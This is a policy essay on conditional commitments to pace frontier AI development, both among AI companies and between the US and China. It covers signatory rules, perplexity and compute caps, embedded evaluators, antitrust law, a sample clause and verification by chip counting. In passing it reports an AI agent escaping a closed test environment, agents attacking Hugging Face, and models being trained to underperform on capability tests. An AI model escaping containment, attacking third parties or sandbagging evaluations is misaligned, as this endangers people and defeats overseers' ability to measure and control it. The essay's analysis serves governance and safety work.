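The terms a company asks for are more revealing. A company trying to capture a market would be unlikely to ask for rules that apply only to the largest training runs and hold back the leader at least as much as its challengers. A waiting period on frontier models is roughly such a rule, since a newcomer far behind the frontier would never have to wait. A company's sacrifices are also informative. Earlier in the year, according to Semafor, Amodei and Hassabis had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Anthropic then delayed a training run by six weeks without regulation. The delay partly answers Sacks, and it also shows that the two men's claim was too strong, since a company can slow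 down alone for about as long as its lead lasts.

Instead of stopping alone, a company could sign a promise to wait 60 days, which would take effect only when every rival named in it had signed the same text. If any refused, the company would have given up nothing, and everyone would know who had refused.

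## Drafting a conditional limit among AI companies

AI companies drafting a promise that takes effect once every named rival has signed the same text still have to decide which rivals to name, what the promise limits and who checks compliance. They also need to know whether signing it would be legal.

### Who has to sign

Suppose five companies, A to E, hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of the computing power used to train frontier models.

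| The agreement starts when these sign | Who can block it alone | If A refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Any four of the five | Nobody | It can start with 70% of computing power, while A advances freely |
| Holders of 80% of computing power | A and B | It does not start |
| All five by name | Each of the five | It does not start |

A headcount is a poor choice here because it could bind the four smaller companies while the largest moved further ahead. The 80 per cent rule prevents that, but it can create new vetoes. If C refuses, the other four hold exactly 80 per cent, so D and E could each block the limit too, much as Russia could block Kyoto after the United States refused to ratify it.

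Computing power is also a doubtful guide to which companies matter. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier, so a company with a modest share of the chips could lead the field.

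Frontier companies are few enough that the agreement can name them. But each named company gets a veto, as under the test-ban treaty, so the drafter should name only companies whose absence would make the others refuse. A company that is well behind can be left off the list for a while. If the nearest outsider is six months behind and continues at full speed while the signatories advance at half speed, it needs a year to catch up.

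### What to limit

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is the most familiar candidate for a limit because inspectors can count chips and hours. California's AI safety law uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. A cap at that level would have stopped few of the Claude models McCandlish described. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks more efficient use of computing power accounts for a very large part of the recent speed-up in AI research. The signatories would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capabilities steady.

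OpenAI has proposed limiting something closer to capability. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Perplexity measures how well it does so:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word, or part of a word, that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 0.25 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a floor that companies agree not to go below.

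On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the case for perplexity as a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He also published OpenAI's own scores, while admitting that they gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with perplexity as the shared measure. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Even a rival that fully agreed with the proposal would therefore have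 no specific terms to sign.

Deciding how far apart to set the limits would be hard. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that. If the limits were 0.05 apart, a company would take more than two years to get from one to the next at the old rate, but less than four months at the new one. OpenAI also measured perplexity on its own code, which its rivals can't use for comparison. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test data.

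Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's curve "in kind", matching OpenAI's unconditional disclosure within two weeks. He supported shared measures but gave three reasons why perplexity alone would make a poor limit.

The first is that perplexity doesn't reflect gains from the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model improves at tasks such as coding through rewards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining result, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower perplexity than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a perplexity limit could have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

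Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily worsen its model's score without weakening the model. Suppose the floor is 3, and a model gives every correct word a probability of 0.4, for a perplexity of 2.5. If its developer makes it give one correct word in ten a probability of 0.04, its perplexity rises to about 3.1, although it predicts the other nine as well as before. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme case, a capable model that never writes the letter Z and so has infinite perplexity. An auditor would spot that at once, but subtler tricks could be hard to tell from ordinary design choices.

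The third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than no limit, but they worry that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit stopped companies from using them. Someone could steal the unused methods, or a company that left the agreement could apply them all at once. This is particularly bad for a conditional commitment, because the longer everyone complied, the more a company would gain by breaking it.

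A score for the finished model would capture both stages of training. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines many tests into one number. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when companies began to focus on reinforcement learning. But *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that tests can no longer reliably show what the best models are unable to do. A limit would also give companies, which normally want high scores, a reason to train models to do badly on the test.

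| What to limit | What inspectors would check | Cheapest way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chips and hours | Use more efficient training methods |
| Perplexity | Predictions on a shared text | Spoil some predictions, or rely on reinforcement learning |
| Capability score | Results on a set of tests | Train the model to underperform |
| Waiting period between models | Dates, and who used which model | Make fewer, larger jumps |
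| Internal use of AI for AI research | What staff and AI agents work on | Relabel the research as safety or product work |

Limiting internal use most directly addresses Kaplan's worry about AI improving itself without human oversight. It is also the hardest limit to define, because the same coding agent may work on both a billing system and a training program. Kaplan suggests tracking how much AI speeds up AI research, how capable finished models are overall, and how well they can evade monitoring.

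The choice also affects who keeps a lead. Suppose A is one month ahead of B and both obey a cap set at A's present level. B reaches the cap a month later, which eliminates A's lead. The same waiting period for both companies would leave A roughly a month ahead. Leaders therefore have reason to prefer waiting periods, while followers have reason to prefer caps. A waiting period also limits how much a company can gain by cheating with progress it has held back, because no company holds back a finished model for longer than the wait. It is probably the best measure to start with, even though it doesn't restrict how large each jump in capability can be.

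### What embedded evaluators can check

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any pacing commitment and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. With employee-like access, the evaluators could see when a training run began and ended, which model staff were using, and how the company divided its computing power.

Evaluators would find it much harder to detect a run on computers the company had rented under another name, or to prove that a researcher had used a forbidden model for a few hours. Small gaps in the records matter too. Suppose a company has a million chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and its logs account for 95 per cent of them. The other 50,000 chips could do about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in a month, which may be enough to train a frontier model if McCandlish's figures are typical. Evaluators therefore have to account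 for nearly all of a company's chips.

Larsen and colleagues think that auditors checking a perplexity limit would have to read the training programs and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

Anthropic's outside evaluators have permanent access, according to Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). Amodei wrote in November that the evaluators had begun work. OpenAI has said it will match this arrangement. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a federal law requiring every frontier developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

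These arrangements are between a company and its own evaluators, whereas a conditional limit depends on what rivals can learn. Each company's evaluators would have to tell the other companies whether it had complied, without revealing how it trains its models. A bank supervisor can demand records by law, but an evaluator who works by invitation can lose access just when a company has something to hide. The signatories should therefore treat a refusal of access as a breach.

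### Pausing when a model fails a danger test

An earlier plan would have companies stop only when tests found something dangerous. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that a developer whose model failed a set of tests for dangerous abilities should pause certain work and that other developers should be told and pause related work too. They would then study the danger, add precautions and resume once they had met stated safety thresholds. The plan has four versions:

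| Version | Who commits | What holds companies to it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer separately | Public pressure |
| Agreement | Developers collectively | Their promises to one another |
| Single auditor | Developers that use the same auditor | The auditor tests every model, and one failure pauses them all |
| Law | All developers | Legal penalties |

A company has less reason to hide a failed test if its rivals pause too, since they don't pull ahead while it fixes the problem. OpenAI paused alone in September, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. Constantin reports that it did so "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI had also paused training after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

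The weakness is that a company can avoid a pause by testing its models less rigorously. A single auditor largely solves this, but the companies would have to trust it with all their unreleased models. The plan also depends on tests that reveal danger in time, and this has become harder since 2023 as models have become too capable for the tests. Alaga and Schuett concluded that the plan was promising but faced practical and legal obstacles, above all antitrust law.

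### Why antitrust law is an obstacle

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing a justification. Lawfare, which publishes legal analysis of security issues, explains that agreements to limit output can be condemned this way, and a pause might look like one.

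Antitrust law makes a conditional pause hard to draft well. A believable pause has to state what starts it, what ends it and who decides. But the more precisely competitors write down these terms, the more their text resembles an agreement about when each will bring products to market. A safety motive may not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because such bidding would endanger public safety.

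Companies can't reliably avoid the problem by making separate promises that refer to one another. In a 1939 case about film distributors, the U.S. Supreme Court held that companies could form an illegal agreement by joining a plan that each knew the others had been invited to join. A company that makes a conditional commitment is openly inviting others to join such a plan.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Antitrust cases usually take many months to reach a first important ruling, so companies can't expect this one to settle the question soon. The leaders' replies to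 Amodei set no date or amount, which makes them weak evidence of an agreement, far weaker than a signed clause would be.

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both positions are reasonable because they fit different kinds of cooperation. A joint limit on progress restricts companies' output, while sharing test methods or incident reports does not. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, and looks for ways to permit it without abandoning the core principles of competition law.

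Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could protect companies that used safety meetings to fix prices or shut out newcomers. Guidance is quicker to issue and easier to withdraw than an exemption. The Justice Department can already tell companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan.

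But guidance does not stop private lawsuits, and customers who win can collect three times their losses. Guidance is probably enough for joint testing and for evaluators who report to several companies. A binding limit on the pace of development needs firmer protection, such as a law that lets an agency approve and supervise a particular agreement.

### A sample clause

With that protection in place, the companies could sign something like this:

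> This agreement binds the companies listed below once all of them have signed. A signatory will not use a new frontier model for research on later models until 60 days after the new model's training ends. An independent evaluator with full access to staff, logs and computing records decides which models the agreement covers and reports every two weeks whether each signatory has complied, disclosing nothing else. If the evaluator finds a breach, the waiting period is suspended for the other signatories until the offender has waited twice the time it skipped. If it finds that an unlisted company has a more capable model than any signatory has, all waiting requirements end. Any signatory may leave on 60 days' notice, and its departure releases the others. The agreement does not cover prices, customers or release dates, and it ends after 12 months unless all signatories renew it.

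The second sentence covers partly trained models, which Anthropic's own 14-day promise left unclear. The penalty requires no fine, but it would deter only a company that wants to return to the agreement, while a deposit would also deter one that doesn't.

### Would a company with a one-month lead sign?

A company deciding whether to sign has to ask how much of its lead it would lose if a rival cheated. While the cheating stays hidden, the honest company loses

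months hidden × (1 − its permitted speed),

where full speed is 1. The table applies this to some invented cases.

| Cheating stays hidden for | Lead lost under a complete stop | Lead lost at half speed | Lead lost at three-quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 1 month | 2 weeks |
| 1 month | 1 month | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 1 week | 4 days |

If a rival's cheating can stay hidden for two months, a company with a one-month lead that agreed to a complete stop could end up a month behind, so it will not sign. Under a limit of half speed, it could lose its whole lead, so it would probably refuse that too.

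The sample clause should slow companies less than the half-speed column suggests. Losing all of AI's help would roughly halve a company's speed, going by METR's finding at Anthropic, but signatories would lose only the extra help from their newest model. If evaluators could reliably detect a breach within two weeks, an honest company would lose at most a week of progress, which a leader could probably accept.

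Nobody yet knows how quickly evaluators would detect a breach. Before signing, the companies could test this by staging harmless mock breaches and timing how long the evaluators took to notice. If detection took two months, reports every two weeks would not help, but the companies could begin with a shorter wait and lengthen it as detection improved.

### Voluntary clauses and a law that binds everyone

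A law would solve several of these problems. No company could veto it or stay outside it, and it could give evaluators a legal right to the records they need. It would also remove most of the antitrust risk, because companies would be following a legal requirement rather than an agreement with competitors. US antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together for legislation.

Companies also have their own interests when they write a clause. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself, pointing out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. A waiting period that preserves everyone's position would benefit the leader. A legislature could at least hear from the newcomers and customers who have no part in the companies' negotiations.

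Some people in the industry also want legal requirements. Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki called in September for mandatory standards enforced through auditors, governments or international bodies. Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering making its voluntary accord binding.

Legislation is slow, and a number fixed in a statute can soon be out of date, as the 10²⁶ threshold shows. A law should therefore create the duty to wait and let an agency decide how long the wait lasts and which models it covers. A weak federal law could also reduce people's protection if it overrode stricter state laws. Amodei wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and doesn't want compliance to shield companies from liability for harm. Mowshowitz agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

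Companies can use a voluntary clause to test the evaluators and the waiting period while legislators work on a law. But they may then argue that the clause has made a law unnecessary. The 12-month limit weakens that argument, because legislators would know that the companies could let the waiting period lapse within a year.

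## Conditional limits on AI between states

The sample clause for AI companies ends if an outsider overtakes the signatories, and a US law could bind every American company but no Chinese ones. Amodei accepted this limit in September 2026, when he said that pacing among democracies is "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes" (quoted by Berkowitz). If American companies slowed by more than that lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

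Even this was a change of position. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) reports that in January Amodei thought slowing down was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless.

### How much delay the lead can buy

The argument assumes that American companies have a lead, that slowing down would use it up, that Chinese developers would keep going at full speed, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of hurrying to prevent one. Amodei, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), defends the last assumption on the grounds that Chinese projects would neglect the danger of losing control of AI. If they kept control anyway, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

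If all four hold, a lead lasts

months of lead ÷ (1 − the leader's speed),

where full speed is 1. A six-month lead lasts a year at half speed and two years at three-quarter speed. Either way, the leader ends up six months behind where it would have been, so going more gently spreads the delay out without adding to it.

Brookings, a Washington think tank, puts the American lead in AI models at several months or more, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the lead in research at a few months. Even a lead this short may be enough for what Anthropic has proposed. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days before using new models for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. But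 Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which no American lead could cover.

The lead in computing power is much larger, at about nine to one by Parrack's estimate. According to an analysis reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, Huawei would supply only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Comparing the two companies overstates the gap between the countries, because Chinese developers also use smuggled chips and rent computers abroad.

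Parrack uses this advantage to argue that slowing down need not use up the lead. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The American company could then slow to little more than half speed and still keep up. Slowing down might also prevent accidents like those that have set OpenAI's work back by weeks or months.

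This is hard to reconcile with the record. A company researching 1.9 times as fast as its rival should gain almost 11 months on it every year, yet American companies still lead Chinese ones by only a few months. Chinese companies must be getting help that the calculation leaves out. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic blames distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Parrack recognises that distillation or theft could erase the lead overnight, and recommends using the time gained by pacing to secure American companies against both.

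### Protecting the lead makes a deal harder

Export controls on chips are the obvious way to make the lead last. Anthropic argued in a policy paper in May that the controls had helped democracies build a substantial advantage in computing power, and that the main task was not to squander it. In his September essay, Amodei likewise asked the US government to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

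China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator quoted by the state-run Global Times, objected that Amodei admitted needing China's cooperation while openly trying to slow China down and widen the American lead.

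That is a fair criticism of the offer, whatever one thinks of the controls. A country asked to reciprocate will compare its position with and without the deal. If it would be second and held back either way, it has little to gain from the deal except safety. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from the view that China will not sign a deal that makes it permanently second. They argue that the United States must therefore be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

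Export controls can hold back China's progress in AI. The United States has to pair a threat to tighten them with a promise to relax them once China accepts a limit, and China has to believe both. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes American policy as divided between bargaining over the controls and enforcing them firmly. If officials might trade the controls away for something unrelated, China has little reason to believe either the threat or the promise.

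The choice of limit could let the country in second place catch up. Equal waiting periods would preserve the American lead, as they would between companies, while a cap at the present American level would erase it. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and the cap is set three months of progress above its present level. American companies would reach the cap after three months and Chinese companies after nine, so the United States would keep some lead until then, and the two would be equal afterwards.

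### Does China have its own reasons to slow down?

China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls for pacing as "fearmongering". *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) attributes this partly to China's fierce opposition to being contained, and says the position may change if Chinese companies start to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), which predates the quarrel, gave a more detailed Chinese view. It correctly described the Anthropic Institute's June statement as a proposal for conditional, collective action that would need both countries. Its practical objections were that companies can train models secretly in private data centres, that models would pass through several generations while governments negotiated, and that no agreement could cover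 every start-up and open-source project. It also questioned Anthropic's motives, since the company had filed to go public three days earlier and had said only vaguely that it was willing to slow down itself.

These objections are mostly about whether a deal would work and whether the offer was sincere, so better terms could answer some of them. They are little evidence that Chinese experts fear losing control of AI. The analysis also cites Western critics who think Anthropic exaggerates how close self-improving AI is.

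There is some evidence that China's top leaders are concerned about AI. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that at the White House in September, Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs. But calling for human control does not commit a government to anything. Better evidence would be a Chinese company delaying a model for safety reasons, or Beijing accepting an inspection.

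Each side may also be basing its conditions on a misreading of the other. China's commerce ministry treated one executive's essay as US policy, although the US president opposed the plan at the time. Americans would make a similar mistake if they took the ministry's reply to an essay about containing China as its final answer to a balanced offer. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead might not reassure anyone, because China could think it was running out of time to act. A 2025 analysis Bauschard cites warned that Beijing might then move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent.

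Lifland would have the United States test China's intentions by pausing first, to show that it was serious, and trying hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it safely could. The US lead limits how long the test could last, but even a short lead would allow a month or two.

### What the two governments have agreed

Before the United States and China held an AI dialogue in September, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged them to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of development. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the dialogue took place while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’* that, by China's account of the summit that followed, the two sides could continue the dialogue and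 jointly prevent the misuse of AI. They also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump spoke of joint guardrails, but neither government published any terms. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the day after the meeting that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*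 (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

None of this is a conditional commitment, because nobody has stated a condition, a response, a way to verify compliance or a way to withdraw. An outsider also could not identify a breach of the military principle, because even a person who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds still counts as involved in the decision.

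If inspectors under a future agreement found a training run they couldn't explain, the government responsible could use the incident channel to account for it before the other side treated it as cheating. Reporting accidents through the channel would also give each government evidence about whether the other's companies face the same dangers.

### What happened when nuclear powers offered restraint

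The United States and the Soviet Union often offered nuclear restraint and asked the other side to match it, with very different results.

| Offer | Response | What nobody verified |
|---|---|---|
| 1958: the United States and Britain would stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union did | The Soviet Union stopped after two more tests, then resumed in 1961 | Preparations for new tests |
| 1985: the Soviet Union stopped testing and asked the United States to join | The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987 | Little: American scientists placed seismometers near the Soviet test site |
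| September 1991: the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons | The Soviet Union made similar pledges eight days later | How many weapons each side started with and destroyed |
| January 1992: the United States would make deep missile cuts if Russia and its neighbours gave up land-based missiles with several warheads | A treaty signed in 1993 that never entered into force | Not applicable |
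| 1990s: the nuclear powers stopped testing one after another | All five recognised powers had stopped by mid-1996 | Very small explosions |

The 1991 exchange, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, was the fastest. President George H. W. Bush ordered the destruction of all American ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and the removal of short-range nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. He called on the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for it to act. Mikhail Gorbachev matched most of these steps and added a one-year pause in testing.

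Both leaders had their own reasons to act, so the situation was close to an assurance problem. After the failed coup that August, they feared that a collapsing Soviet state would lose control of thousands of scattered warheads, and the American weapons in Europe had lost most of their purpose. Because they moved quickly, the two sides never exchanged full lists of their weapons, and estimates of the Soviet stock ranged from about 12,000 to more than 20,000. The United States later complained that Russia had not completely kept its word, but nobody could settle the matter without a starting number.

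Four months later Bush made a truly conditional offer, and it fared worse. It led to the START II treaty, which became entangled in a dispute over missile defence. One pair of cases can't show that the condition was to blame, because in the second, Bush asked Russia to give up weapons it valued much more.

The nuclear test pauses show how a third country can strain an agreement between two. France first tested in 1960, and the Soviet government cited French tests when it resumed its own the following year. The Soviets had secretly prepared a large series of tests, while the United States was largely unready. In 1993 President Clinton extended the American pause on condition that no other country tested. China tested that October, and Clinton kept the pause anyway. The condition would have let any nuclear power end the American pause by testing, but the United States had little need for more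 tests and could ignore it.

AI resembles the worst features of both cases. Neither government regards its best models as obsolete, and a training run doesn't shake the ground.

### Counting chips and catching cheats

Leicht and Singer warn that the science of verifying AI limits is still young. Most proposals start with chips because models and ideas are much easier to hide. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) distinguishes methods that one country can use alone from those that need the other's cooperation. A country can use satellites and intelligence to find large data centres without permission, but only inspectors inside them can find out what the chips are doing.

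In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that the records matched the training it had declared. The sample can be small. If a country declares a million chips and uses 5 per cent of them for a forbidden run, inspectors who check 60 chips at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 50,000 involved. If it uses 1 per cent, they need to check about 300 for the same chance.

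Undeclared chips are the harder problem. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 hidden chips would need almost ten months to complete 10²⁶ operations, but 100,000 would need only a month. The smaller site might go unnoticed because it would draw roughly as much power as a large factory, while the larger one would draw about as much as a small city. Inspectors would therefore also need sales and production records. Export controls make those records less complete because smuggled chips don't appear in them, and China couldn't make an accurate declaration unless the buyers of those chips admitted having them.

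The methods used to verify limits on AI can each be imperfect if states combine several of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. Three independent checks that each catch half of all violations would together catch 87.5 per cent. But some of the devices don't exist yet, and one well-run deception might defeat several checks at once.

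A country's lead in AI affects how much verification each side needs. Suppose the United States is six months ahead when both countries agree to develop AI at half speed. If China cheated undetected for four months, the United States would still be four months ahead. If the United States cheated for as long, China would fall from six months behind to eight. China therefore has more reason to demand strict inspections, although American negotiators may expect the opposite.

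### Who must ratify

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights takes effect after five ratifications, including three by members of the organisation, and a country can leave on about three months' notice. These terms suit a treaty whose duties are worthwhile whoever else joins, but they would not work for a treaty meant to limit an AI race, because five small countries could bring it into force without the countries that are racing.

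A proposed "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group, would have countries stop dangerous training if humans were about to lose control of AI. Its condition concerns the technology, so it doesn't settle whether one country must stop if another does not. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, comes closer to addressing this problem. It proposes limiting the size of training runs, tracking chips and building a coalition around the United States and China.

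A weighted share is a poor way to ensure that both the United States and China join. Suppose the United States holds 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 8 per cent and everyone else 20 per cent, which keeps Parrack's nine-to-one ratio between the two countries.

| The agreement starts when these ratify | Could it start without China? | Who could block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Any five countries | Yes | Nobody |
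| Holders of 55% of computing power | Yes, with the United States alone | The United States |
| Holders of 95% of computing power | No | The United States, China and any other country with more than 5% |
| The United States and China by name | No | Each of the two |

It is better to name the two countries that must ratify before the treaty takes effect. The nuclear test-ban treaty has not taken effect because 44 states each had a veto. If two countries each have a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of each other, the chance that both do is about 90 per cent. Each would have a veto in practice anyway, since neither will accept a strict limit that doesn't bind the other.

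Arms-control treaties typically let a state withdraw on three or six months' notice when extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The American lead in AI is about six months, so limits and inspections should continue until the last day of the notice period, and both sides should be released at the same time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would also require inspectors to certify during that period that the departing state could no longer build dangerous systems, but a state leaving in order to build them would be unlikely to cooperate.

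### When a third country catches up

An outsider two years behind the signatories would catch up in four years if the signatories slowed to half speed, and in two if they stopped. Theft could shorten either period to a day, so besides limiting their models, signatories should have to protect them from theft and restrict the release of any that would help an outsider catch up.

They can also give the third country reasons to join. They could refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that stay outside and reject inspection, while supplying those that accept the same limit, as the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs. This would work best if the countries that supply chipmaking equipment took part, so they should be among the first invited. The refusal would be less effective against a country that had already stockpiled chips or learned to make them.

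The agreement should specify in advance what happens if an outsider keeps gaining. If a clause released both signatories as soon as the outsider caught up, the outsider could end the agreement by catching up, and the signatories would have no time to respond. It would be safer to require a joint review once the outsider came within six months of the limit. If the outsider still refused to join, the signatories could raise the limit equally, by just enough to stay ahead, and lower it again once the outsider accepted inspection.
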